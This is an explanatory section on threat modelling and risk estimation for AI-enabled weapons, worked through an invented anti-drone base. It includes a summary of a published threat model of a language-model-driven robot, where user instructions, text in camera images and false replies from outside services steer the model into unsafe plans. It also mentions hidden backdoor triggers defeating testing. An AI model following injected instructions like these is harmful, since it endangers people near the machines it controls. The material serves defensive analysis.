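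## How is a threat model for such a system built?

A threat model starts from a particular system, because the same gun or camera faces different dangers in different places. The people responsible for the system name the losses they can't accept, diagram how data moves, and look for threats at each trust boundary. *Threat Modeling*, a guide to Microsoft's version of the method by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, notes that there are several approaches and no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model.

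An invented military base can serve as an example. Sixty cameras watch its fence and roads, and AI software searches the video for people on a watchlist. A gun shoots at drones after an operator approves the target, and keeps firing until the operator stops it. Command software combines camera alerts, radar tracks and a list of friendly aircraft into one picture, and labels each track for the gun's operator. An update server receives new software from the suppliers and passes it on to the other three systems.

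### Naming the losses

The team agrees on four losses:

- The gun hits a bystander or a friendly aircraft.
- An incoming drone gets through.
- An enemy uses the camera feed to target the base.
- Guards go after the wrong person.

Commercial software teams usually start from a different list of losses. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), which recommended a threat model to Microsoft's developers, covers losses of privacy and sensitive data, and interrupted service. A team that used this list for a gun would protect its files well but might never consider what the gun could hit.

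*A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) shows how to get such a list from the people who know the system. The researchers brought together two commanders, two designers and an analyst to discuss a small military reconnaissance drone. The group ranked losses caused by missing or wrong information above the loss of the drone itself. Motion sensors could take over if satellite navigation failed, but the mission would fail without video, so the researchers gave priority to protecting the integrity of the video. The same aircraft would need a different list if it were armed. Nobody at the meeting represented the people living under the flight path, although the final list did include harm to civilians.

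### Drawing the data flows

A data flow diagram shows a system as programs, stored data, outside people or systems, and arrows for the data moving between them. According to *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), software engineers first used these four elements, and security experts later added trust boundaries. On the base, the team draws boundaries around the command software, the gun and the update server. The table lists the main boundary crossings, including those where data leaves the computers and reaches people.

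| Crossing | What passes | What the receiver takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings to cameras and radar | Light and radio echoes | The scene is real |
| Cameras to command software | Video and alerts | The video is live and comes from the right camera |
| Air headquarters to command software | List of friendly aircraft | The list is complete and current |
| Command software to gun | Tracks with labels | The labels are right |
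| Operator to gun | Orders to fire and stop | The person at the console is the operator on duty |
| Suppliers to update server, then to devices | New software | Software with a valid signature is safe |
| Command software to guards | Alerts | The person in the picture is the person on the watchlist |

One of Hernan and colleagues' rules for spotting a bad diagram is that all stored data needs someone who writes it and someone who reads it. If the base's diagram shows video flowing into an archive that nobody reads, the team has left someone out, perhaps a maintenance company with remote access.

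The last column matters most at the update server. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) argues that whoever receives something across a trust boundary must work out what it proves before relying on it. An intruder with the supplier's secret key could have produced a valid signature on an update, and the signature may not show that the update was meant for this model of gun.

### Attackers and assumptions

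The team next decides which classes of attacker to consider, which for this base include an enemy army and a bribed or careless contractor. It also writes down its assumptions, since unwritten ones are hard to challenge. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives examples, such as assuming that everyone who logs in means well, and recommends considering what happens if each assumption is false.

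Suppose the base's team has assumed that the operator can always check a target through the gun's camera. This assumption fails in fog, when the operator has only the label from the command software. The base needs another check for foggy days, or it must accept that on those days a wrong label may be enough to bring down a helicopter.

### STRIDE at one crossing

STRIDE, the scheme Kohnfelder and Garg recommended, is named for the initials of six kinds of threat, each of which violates a property the system should have. The table applies all six to the tracks that the command software sends to the gun.

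| Threat | Property it violates | Example on the base |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Another computer poses as the command software |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes a label from friendly to hostile |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | After a bad shot, the person who set the label can plausibly deny it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper learns what the radar can see |
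| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of messages blanks the console as a drone approaches |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A user who may only view tracks gains the power to label them |

In STRIDE, spoofing means claiming a false identity. A transmitter that imitates a navigation satellite fits this definition, but a fake scene in front of a camera fits it less well.

Strictly, only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to the data flow itself, while the other three concern the programs and people at its ends. Analysts who work through a diagram one element at a time check each element only for the kinds of threat that apply to it. In a variant called STRIDE-per-interaction, analysts examine a flow together with its two ends, as in the table.

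This is thorough but produces a lot of material. For a small base, seven crossings and six kinds of threat make 42 questions, many with several answers. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, lists STRIDE's known weaknesses: it identifies too many threats, depends on the quality of the diagram, doesn't rank the risks, and leaves out who is acting and whether they had permission.

Whether someone has permission matters on the base. A contractor with a valid login might remove a helicopter from the list of friendly aircraft. An analyst could call this tampering, and Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying too much about labels. But a standard remedy for tampering, checking that nobody altered the list on its way to the command software, would not detect the change.

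STRIDE can also miss dangers that arise only when parts work together. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports this limit from a trial on a test system for power grid measurements, though the method worked well on individual components. Hernan and colleagues concede that even if every component resists a threat, they can't prove that the combined system does.

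Suppose the air headquarters sends its list once a minute, while the radar updates every second. A helicopter that takes off just after the list arrives will appear as an unknown aircraft for most of a minute. Every message is genuine, unaltered and on schedule, so a STRIDE analysis of each crossing could easily miss the problem.

### STPA-Sec and the order to fire

STPA-Sec starts from what the system must not do. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) adapted it from STPA, a method for preventing accidents, and shifted attention from the attacker to the structure that let the system become vulnerable.

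Analysts name the losses, then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as the gun firing while a friendly aircraft is in its line of fire. A broken radar is a possible cause of that hazard, not a hazard itself. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards, so that people can review the list and notice gaps.

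The analysts then diagram who controls what. On the base, the commander sets rules for the operator, the operator controls the gun, and the screen shows the operator what is happening. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. The handbook's example is a controller who believes an aircraft is descending when it is climbing, the same mistake the crew of the *Vincennes* made.

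Next the analysts work out when each command would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for the order to fire.

| How the order can be unsafe | Example on the base | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator gives it when it should not be given | A friendly helicopter is in the line of fire | Friendly aircraft hit |
| The operator doesn't give it | A hostile drone is approaching | Drone gets through |
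| The operator gives it at the wrong time | The drone is already too close to stop | Drone gets through |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The drone is down but the gun keeps firing towards a village | Bystander hit |

Each entry has to state when the order is unsafe, because an order that was always unsafe would be left out of the design. The team then turns the entries into rules, such as "the gun must not fire while a friendly aircraft is in its line of fire". Comparing the rules shows that some conflict. An extra check before firing protects the helicopter, but the time it takes makes a drone more likely to get through. STPA-Sec requires the team to decide how long the check may take, but doesn't determine the answer.

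Finally, the analysts look for ways each rule could fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two broad groups of causes. Either the controller gives an unsafe command, or someone or something fails to carry out a safe one, as when the operator releases the trigger but the signal never reaches the gun. Carter and colleagues describe a case from the first group, in which the operator of an armed drone fires on friendly troops because a sensor showed nobody there. They note that blocking the sensor might be enough to cause this.

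The handbook tells analysts to assume the worst case and keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard exists. The team therefore may not delete the first row on the grounds that the operator would notice a helicopter.

### What STPA-Sec leaves out

In *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022) applied all three methods to a model of a modern ship, including CORAS, which relies on diagrams and experts' brainstorming. Using STPA-Sec, they found 17 ways an order to start a ballast pump could be unsafe. The pump moves water to keep the ship balanced. If the bridge sends wrong figures, the engine controller might run the pump correctly on those figures and tilt the ship, even though every part works.

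However, STPA-Sec didn't show them how an intruder could get into the engine controller. It also neglected confidentiality. Someone who copies the base's camera feed causes no unsafe command, so a team that looked only at commands could miss the theft. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes a later version, STPA-SafeSec, that is meant to cover security problems unrelated to safety.

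Sahay and colleagues recommend using the threats found with STRIDE as input to STPA-Sec. They compared the methods on paper and didn't check the results against real attacks, so their work shows that the methods find different problems but not which finds more of the important ones.

Carter and colleagues, who support STPA-Sec, compare defending against one threat after another to whack-a-mole, and say that defenders may ignore a vulnerability if it has no effect on the mission. Ignoring such vulnerabilities saves effort, but it is risky when attackers combine several weaknesses, as Microsoft warns they do. For example, a camera that shows only a car park may seem irrelevant to the gun, but an attacker could use it to learn when the gun's crew arrives.

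### Attack trees

Neither method takes account of how difficult an attack is. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, describes one way to do so. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into smaller goals. At some points the attacker needs only one of several alternatives, and at others the attacker needs them all. Here is a small tree for the base, with invented costs:

- Goal: the operator fires at a friendly helicopter (the attacker needs all three)
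  - The helicopter is in range
    - Learn the flight schedule: $20,000
  - The console shows it as hostile (any one is enough)
    - Bribe someone to remove it from the friendly list: $50,000
    - Break in and change its label: $200,000
    - Tamper with an update: $2 million
  - The operator sees nothing to contradict the console (any one is enough)
    - Wait for fog: free
    - Block the gun's camera: $30,000

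If any one of several alternatives is enough, the cost is that of the cheapest. If the attacker needs all of them, the cost is their sum. The cheapest attack here costs $20,000 + $50,000 + $0, or $70,000.

The team can now test countermeasures. If two people must approve every change to the list, and bribing both would cost $400,000, an attacker will prefer to break in, which costs $220,000. Making the list even safer would not raise the cost of that attack. If the operator must also call the control tower before firing, the attacker has to block that call as well, however the label was changed. If blocking the call costs $30,000, every route costs $30,000 more.

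Attack trees can correct a team's instincts. Schneier's example is the email encryption program PGP, whose users worried about key length although an attacker could much more easily record what they typed. But a tree contains only the attacks that someone thought of. If the costs are right, the cheapest attack costs at most $70,000, but one that nobody thought of might cost less. Schneier suggests giving the tree to another person to extend, over several months if necessary.

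Money is also not every attacker's main concern. A state may pay $2 million for a tampered update if it wants to affect every gun of that model. Schneier therefore insists on combining the tree with knowledge of the attackers. Each step in the tree can also be given other values, such as its likelihood of success.

### Two chains to a loss

After listing the threats, the team traces the steps by which the worst ones could lead to a loss. In one such sequence, someone with a contractor's login makes a friendly helicopter look hostile.

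| Step | What would block it |
|---|---|
| An attacker obtains a contractor's login | A login that also requires a physical key |
| The attacker removes a helicopter from the friendly list | A second person who must approve changes |
| The command software labels the helicopter hostile | An identification signal from the helicopter that overrides the list |
| The operator approves the target | A call to the control tower |
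| The gun fires | A separate mechanism that keeps the gun from firing into the landing corridor |

The other chain joins the cameras to the gun, although the intruder never touches the gun.

| Step | What would block it |
|---|---|
| An intruder gets into the camera network | Prompt repairs and a separate network |
| The intruder copies video for weeks | An alarm for unusual outgoing data |
| The video shows when the gun's crew changes shifts and where soldiers sleep | Cameras that don't cover these places, or irregular shifts |
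| The enemy sends drones during a shift change | Shifts that overlap |
| A drone hits the barracks | Shelters and a second defence |

The team should file each chain under the point where the attacker enters, as Liu and colleagues do. If it filed the helicopter chain under "gun", because the harm happens there, it might spend its money on the gun and leave the contractor's login as weak as before.

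The blocks also need to be independent. If the helicopter's identification codes reach the gun through the same command software as the friendly list, an attacker with one login might defeat both checks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have lost two safeguards in a similar way.

A block also has to be fast enough. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* tells designers to record each part's required reaction time before choosing defences. A protective relay in a power grid may work in cycles of four milliseconds, too short for a slow check. On the base, a second person has time to approve a change to the friendly list, but a similar delay would be dangerous once a drone is in sight.

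According to Microsoft, a useful entry in the finished model identifies the attacker, the conditions the attack requires, the attacker's actions and their consequences. The team should also record any risk it decides to accept, preferably with the name of the person who accepted it. Otherwise nobody will know later whether the base accepted the risk or overlooked it.

### Catalogues of known attacks

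STRIDE gives categories of threat, not methods of attack. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), which deals with cars, therefore advises analysts to add sources that describe how attackers behave. Nagaraja and colleagues use three:

- MITRE ATT&CK, from an American non-profit organisation, lists techniques for attacking computer networks, such as using a stolen account or altering data in transit.
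- MITRE ATLAS lists techniques for attacking machine-learning systems, such as images crafted to fool a model.
- The OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, from a software security foundation, lists risks such as prompt injection and giving a model more authority than its task requires.

For the base, the team would look up the contractor's login in ATT&CK and the camera search software in ATLAS. It would need the OWASP list only if a language model did some of the work, such as summarising alerts. The gun's motors fit better in a separate version of ATT&CK for industrial control systems. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes this version as a table of 12 tactics and more than 100 techniques that attackers have used against real industrial equipment.

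The catalogues help a team remember known attacks, but an attack's absence from them is only weak evidence that it's unlikely. Few people have published attacks on anti-drone guns, for example. Nagaraja and colleagues also find that each of their three sources covers one layer of a robot and none fully covers how the layers interact. They file false satellite signals under ATT&CK's entry for altering data in transit, which is a rough fit because the attacker sends new messages rather than altering the satellites' own.

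### A published example

In April 2026 Nagaraja and colleagues published a threat model of a ground robot that takes its plans from a large language model. A nearby server collects the user's instructions and the sensor data, sends them to a language model run by another company, and turns the reply into commands. The researchers drew one trust boundary around the server and another around the robot. They left the language model outside both and treated every answer from it as advice that might be unsafe. They then applied STRIDE at six points where data crosses a trust boundary.

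| Crossing | Example of a threat |
|---|---|
| User and server | A false status report hides the robot's unsafe behaviour |
| Server and language model | The model proposes full speed in a confined space |
| Outside camera and server | An attacker replaces the video |
| Outside services and the server or model | A service supplies a false map |
| Server and robot | An attacker replays an old command that is no longer safe |
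| Robot and surroundings | A misleading sign or false satellite signal deceives the sensors |

The researchers traced three chains from these crossings to dangerous movement. In one, a malicious instruction from a user leads the model to produce a dangerous plan, which the server passes to the robot. Their attack tree for this chain has three conditions that must all hold: the instruction reaches the model, the model produces an unsafe plan, and nothing catches the plan before the robot moves. The third condition holds in their design because no component between the user and the wheels independently checks whether a plan is safe.

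Another chain starts with words or an image in front of the outside camera. Software turns the picture into a written description of the scene, and the language model follows an instruction in that description. Misleading camera input would normally cause the robot to misjudge an object, but here it can change the entire plan.

The remaining chain is the hardest for the robot's owner to notice. While preparing its answer, the language model queries an outside service, which returns a false statement that the obstacle-avoidance rule no longer applies in a certain area. This exchange happens on the model provider's side, so the owner's server has no record of it. If false content from any of the chains gets into the server's memory, it can also affect later plans without further action by the attacker.

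Repudiation was a problem at every crossing because no component kept a log that an intruder couldn't secretly alter. After an accident, investigators couldn't have told whether the user, the model, a sensor or the network had caused it.

The researchers support each chain with at least one published attack, including RoboPAIR for the one that begins with a user, but they didn't carry out the chains on a physical robot. They also chose to analyse a design that lacks the safety check, so the model shows what could happen to such a robot but doesn't estimate how many robots lack the check.

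### What a weapon's threat model has to add

Nagaraja and colleagues exclude states, groups of robots, supply-chain compromise of the language model, physical destruction, and attackers who start with privileged access from their threat model. The base's team can't leave out any of these. The attack chain involving the helicopter, for instance, begins with a contractor's login.

To include the supply chain, the team has to extend its diagram beyond the site perimeter. It adds each supplier as an outside party, along with whoever provided the training data for the camera software. For each delivery, the team asks what evidence it has that the product is genuine and unaltered. The Quantum Systems case shows why the diagram should include mission-planning software as well as the software inside the weapon.

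A state can attack in several ways at once, for example by jamming the radio to the control tower, changing labels in the command software and launching drones. The team therefore shouldn't assume that its safeguards will fail one at a time. The team should also assume that the enemy has captured and studied a gun of the same model. Hernan and colleagues list a similar principle for ordinary software, which is to assume that attackers have the source code and the specifications.

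If the system has several guns, the team has to ask how many of them each threat would affect. Having several guns can also create a problem without any intruder. The *STPA Handbook* warns that when two controllers share a task, each may rely on the other to act. For example, if two guns cover the same road, each operator may leave a drone for the other to shoot down.

A weapon also can't safely default to stopping when it detects something wrong, as a ground robot often can. If the gun stops, the people it protects are exposed, and if it carries on, it may hit a helicopter. The team therefore has to decide for each threat what the gun should do when it can't trust its data, and the answer may differ between a quiet period and an air raid.

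A drone would need yet another version of the threat model. Nagaraja and colleagues expect an aircraft to be harder to tamper with by hand, but its longer radio link and dependence on satellite navigation give attackers more opportunities. Moving the language model on board would remove the threats to its network connection, but would also put all the processing in one small computer that an enemy could recover from a wreck.

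## How can the risk be estimated when few attacks are known?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker hijacking a weapon's choice of target, so nobody can estimate from past cases how often such attacks hurt people. Analysts can instead split the attack into steps and estimate each one, since there is better evidence for some steps than for the whole attack. For instance, hackers have broken into military suppliers, and engineers can test whether a safety mechanism works.

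### One gun, one year

Suppose the anti-drone gun at the invented base has an interlock, a separate mechanism that blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions are met. The numbers below are also invented and cover one year.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gains access | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The access reaches the firing decision | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| The interlock fails to block the shot | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
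| Someone is in danger | 0.2 | 0.0003 |

The result is 0.0003, or about one harmful event in 3,300 years of operating such a gun.

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. The 0.05 is therefore the chance that the interlock fails once an attacker has reached the firing decision, not its failure rate in normal use. If the interlock runs on the software the attacker has compromised, that chance might be 0.8. The result would then be 0.0048, sixteen times higher, with the same gun, attacker and number of people nearby. An analyst who took the 0.05 from the manufacturer's tests of uncompromised guns would miss this increase.

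The last step has a similar problem, because the figure of 0.2 assumes that people are in danger a fifth of the time and that the attacker strikes at random. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that an attacker may wait until success is likely enough. Someone watching the base through its own cameras could wait for a helicopter, which would raise the 0.2 to nearly 1 and the original result to almost 0.0015.

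When nobody knows how the steps depend on each other, an analyst can still set an upper limit on the chain's likelihood. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) uses the likelihood of the least likely step, because the chain can't succeed more often than that step does. For the gun this gives 0.05, more than 160 times the product of the steps' likelihoods. The limit is safe but not very sensitive to design changes, since moving the interlock onto the compromised software would only double it.

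### Five hundred guns

Suppose an army has 500 such guns, each with a 0.0003 chance of a harmful event in a year. The expected number of events is 500 × 0.0003, or 0.15 a year, regardless of how the failures are related, but the pattern of events the army would experience depends heavily on that relationship.

| How the guns fail | Chance of any harm in a year | Events if it happens | Expected events |
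|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 14% | Usually 1 | 0.15 |
| One attack defeats every interlock, but people are in danger at only some sites | 0.15% | About 100 | 0.15 |
| One shared flaw harms people at every site | 0.03% | 500 | 0.15 |

The average doesn't show the difference because it is the number of accidents multiplied by their probability, so a small chance of a huge number can have the same average as a moderate chance of one. An army can inspect the other 499 guns after a single accident, but it has no time to do so if 100 accidents happen in one night. Harm at every site at once is the least realistic case, since people won't be in front of every gun at the same moment.

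Past experience also provides little evidence about shared flaws. If the guns fail independently, the army has a 78 per cent chance of at least one harmful event within ten years, so a decade without one would be mildly reassuring. If they all share one flaw, a decade without a harmful event is 99.7 per cent likely even though the flaw is present.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, recommends presenting results as a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance of exceeding each size of loss. For independent guns, the curve would start at 14 per cent and drop to nearly zero before ten events. For the flaw that harms people everywhere, it would stay at 0.03 per cent up to 500 events.

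### Why clean tests prove little

Suppose the gun's makers run 300 trials and it never fires at the wrong thing. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave a rule for such cases in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, as a reminder to surgeons who reported no deaths. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30. For 300 trials the limit is 1 per cent, because a gun with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

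A failure rate just under 1 per cent is not very low for a weapon that may judge thousands of objects a month. By the same rule, an army would need 10,000 gun-years without harm to show directly that a gun harms someone less than 0.0003 times a year, the chain's final figure. That would take 20 years with all 500 guns, and it would be enough only if the guns fail independently.

The limit holds only for independent trials. Playing the same recorded helicopter flight 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300. The limit also requires that someone could have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Testers of a gun might record wrong shots but not wrong labels that the crew corrected.

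Most importantly, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and an attacker chooses the conditions. Suppose the gun mistakes a helicopter for a drone only under a combination of light, angle and radar echo that occurs once in 10,000 approaches. Three hundred ordinary trials would have a 3 per cent chance of revealing the error, but an attacker who learned of the combination and could recreate it could cause the error almost every time. A backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows is the extreme case of this problem.

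Attackers also change their methods when defences improve. *FlyTrap*, for example, redesigned its attacks to evade an alarm. Test results based on past attacks may therefore not hold for future ones.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying several upper limits from tests of the steps in a chain makes the combined estimate even more pessimistic. A chain whose steps engineers have tested could then look more dangerous than one whose probabilities are best guesses.

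### Asking experts

Where tests and records are insufficient, analysts usually ask experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) show how much work this takes in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled the risk from each of nine types of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage. To get the probability of success, they broke an attack into steps and multiplied the conditional probabilities, as in the gun's chain.

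For one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second round of estimates. This model alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert per round.

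The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and less about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. One expert's estimate of a value for an attack with AI was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Only some of the experts whose answers were far from the group's showed caution by giving wide ranges.

For the remaining eight types of attack, the researchers had a language model play five invented experts. On the ransomware model, its probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps grew when the estimates were multiplied together, and the human experts' estimates of how much AI raised the total risk were in places more than ten times higher than the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise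 against using their exact figures for decisions, but defend publishing them, arguing that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

A larger panel of experts can still be wrong as a group. The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years at 21 per cent on average if current practices continued, with a 95 per cent interval from about 15 to 28 per cent. The interval measures how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far off they might all be. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

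Analysts of nuclear war also have few cases to work from. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that expert opinion is often the only source available for parts of the problem. It suggests that comparing the risk under different options may be more useful to a decision-maker than an absolute figure. In the gun example, the estimate of 0.0003 is unreliable, but the sixteenfold reduction in risk from a truly separate interlock doesn't depend on the chance of access, because that factor cancels out.

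### Attackers who do their own research

The US Department of Homeland Security estimated terrorism risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and its consequences. Brown and Cox object to this formula because an attacker, unlike an earthquake, might read the risk assessment and act on it. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker deliberately picks the one in the middle, the ranking is wrong because the attacker used it.

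Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may still learn things that the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Defending against B is the obvious choice if the attacker knows only these odds. Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. The table gives the resulting expected deaths.

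| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend only against B | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work (and prefers A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the option with the least bad worst case, which here means defending against both plans. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation. It adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing extra.

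Success rates from past attacks can mislead in a similar way, because they depend partly on who chose each type of attack. In another of their invented examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and those of type B only 11 per cent, which makes A look like the priority for defence. The attacker's elite members mostly chose A, but both elite and ordinary members did better with B. Elite members succeeded 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, and ordinary members 5 per cent with A and 10 per cent with B. If better defences against A push everyone towards B, the success rate for each group roughly doubles.

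Ezell, a defender of the formula, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answer that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right about the logic, but Ezell's objection about scale still matters because a game-theoretic model needs a list of the attacker's options and goals, and for a real base that list would also come from experts.

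Brown and Cox go further and cite research in which experts' forecasts of political events and conflicts were slightly less useful than random guesses. This is a reason to distrust estimates of the chain's first factor, the chance that somebody attacks and gets in, but a much weaker reason to distrust estimates for the interlock, which engineers can take apart and examine.

### Ranges, scores and false precision

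A single figure such as 0.0003 looks more certain than it is. The team could instead give each factor a range, such as 0.03 to 0.3 for access, 0.1 to 0.6 for reaching the firing decision, 0.02 to 0.2 for the interlock, and 0.1 to 0.5 for someone being in danger. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.000006, and multiplying the highest gives 0.018, which is 3,000 times as high.

The factors are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor and multiplies them. If the draws are independent and every doubling within a range is equally likely, 90% of the results fall between about 0.00005 and 0.002. This range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, but it covers only the uncertainties included in the model. The 0.0048 for an interlock on compromised software falls outside the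 range because the team was wrong about the design, not just about a number.

Many organisations avoid probabilities and use a risk matrix, a table that turns ratings such as "frequent" and "marginal" into a priority. Krisper lists 24 problems with such methods and repeats an example from earlier work. Under an American military standard, a one-ounce fuel leak five times an hour would arguably rate "medium" and a ten-pound leak once a week "high", although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week and the second only ten.

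Replacing words such as "high" and "moderate" with numbers can make the estimate worse. If "high" is 3 and "moderate" is 2, their product is 6, but that number has no defined unit. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives attacks a feasibility of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, because precise data are generally unavailable. On this scale, the easiest attack is rated at most four times as feasible as the hardest, even if the real difference is a thousandfold. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

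Talbot (2023), in *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, replies that many critics blame the matrix for flaws in how people use it, and that blind trust in probability distributions is just as bad. The second point is fair, since a simulation can make a guess look rigorous just as a colour code can. The first doesn't answer the fuel example, in which the users apply the table as intended and still get the order wrong. A matrix may help people in a meeting sort a long list, but nobody should multiply its scores or use them to choose between two expensive safeguards.

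### Ranking by consequence

If the likelihood of attacks is mostly guesswork, a team can rank threats by their effects. For the 500 guns, a tampered update would rank first because it could reach every gun. A blocked camera on one gun would rank much lower, even if it happened every month. Brown and Cox favour a related approach, which the US military uses for infrastructure. Analysts ask what the worst attack within an adversary's abilities would do, and then where spending would best help the system keep working or recover.

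If the team uses only this ranking, anyone can put a threat at the top by inventing a bigger disaster. The team can limit this by requiring a complete chain of steps for each threat, all of which a named class of attacker could carry out. It should also compare how much money and time the countermeasures require. A measure that requires little of either and prevents the worst outcome, such as updating ten guns first and waiting a week before updating the rest, is worth taking under almost any estimate of likelihood.

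### How to judge a threat model

The first step is to list the possible attack paths, because any path left out gets a probability of zero. A later National Academies report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), calls for a realistic and in principle complete description of how the present could lead to the feared outcome. No team can produce a complete description, but a team can test its model against incidents it didn't use to build the model. For example, a model that covered only hacking would omit the exploding-pager attack on Hezbollah.

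Critics should be able to see the assumptions and change them. Anyone reading the gun's chain should be able to find the 0.05, learn whether it came from a test or a guess, replace it with 0.8 and see how the result changes. The National Academies likewise consider results most valuable when the method is clear and others can repeat it.

A good model also makes predictions that can be tested before anyone gets hurt. With the invented figures, 500 guns should have about 50 break-ins a year, of which 15 should reach a firing decision and fewer than one should get past an interlock. If the army finds 200 break-ins, the estimated break-in rate is too low. If it finds none, either the estimate is too high or the army isn't detecting them.

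Predicting only the final harm is a much weaker test. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting international crises, which found that simple models came close to the target of 80 per cent accuracy largely by predicting no change, but missed every conflict that began or ended. Similarly, as far as the public record shows, a model that predicted no hijacked weapons would have been right every year so far.

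Finally, the team has to revise the model when events change the risk. Murray and colleagues expect to adapt and replace theirs constantly as criminals change tactics. They defined "state of the art" by the AI models available in October 2025, well before AI agents broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network unaided.

A single incident can change an estimate substantially. Suppose the team considers two possibilities equally likely: the interlock is independent of the compromised software and fails 5 per cent of the time, or it has a hidden dependence on that software and fails 80 per cent of the time. Another base then reports that an intruder's false order got past the same model of interlock at the first attempt. If bases also report blocked attempts, this failure raises the probability of a hidden dependence from 50 to 94 per cent, and the estimated yearly risk for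 each gun from about 0.0026 to 0.0045.

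## Which safeguards stop a compromise from becoming physical harm?

A safeguard can break the attack chain at any point. Safeguards that act early, such as login checks, protect against many kinds of harm, including video theft. Those that act late, such as a mechanism that blocks a gun, prevent fewer kinds but can work even when nobody has noticed the intruder.

### Keeping attackers out

Signed updates protect a device only as long as the signing key stays secret. A supplier can keep the key on a computer with no network connection and require two employees to approve each signature. The device should also refuse any version older than the one it runs, because an attacker could otherwise install a genuine old update with a known flaw. These precautions delay urgent software fixes, which matters to an army whose enemy keeps changing its jamming methods.

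The best official advice on checking suppliers concerns industrial equipment. In December 2025 the NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, announced that it was releasing the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partner agencies in several countries. The guidance tells owners to ask suppliers for a list of software components, the location of any AI models, and a way to switch AI features off. A component list helps an army find every weapon that contains a newly discovered flaw, but it wouldn't have exposed Hezbollah's rigged pagers, because a deceptive supplier can leave things off the list.

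The guidance also recommends that industrial networks push data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems persistent access. On the invented base, the cameras would send alerts to the command software, which would have no login to the cameras. This would make it harder for an intruder in the command software to reach the cameras.

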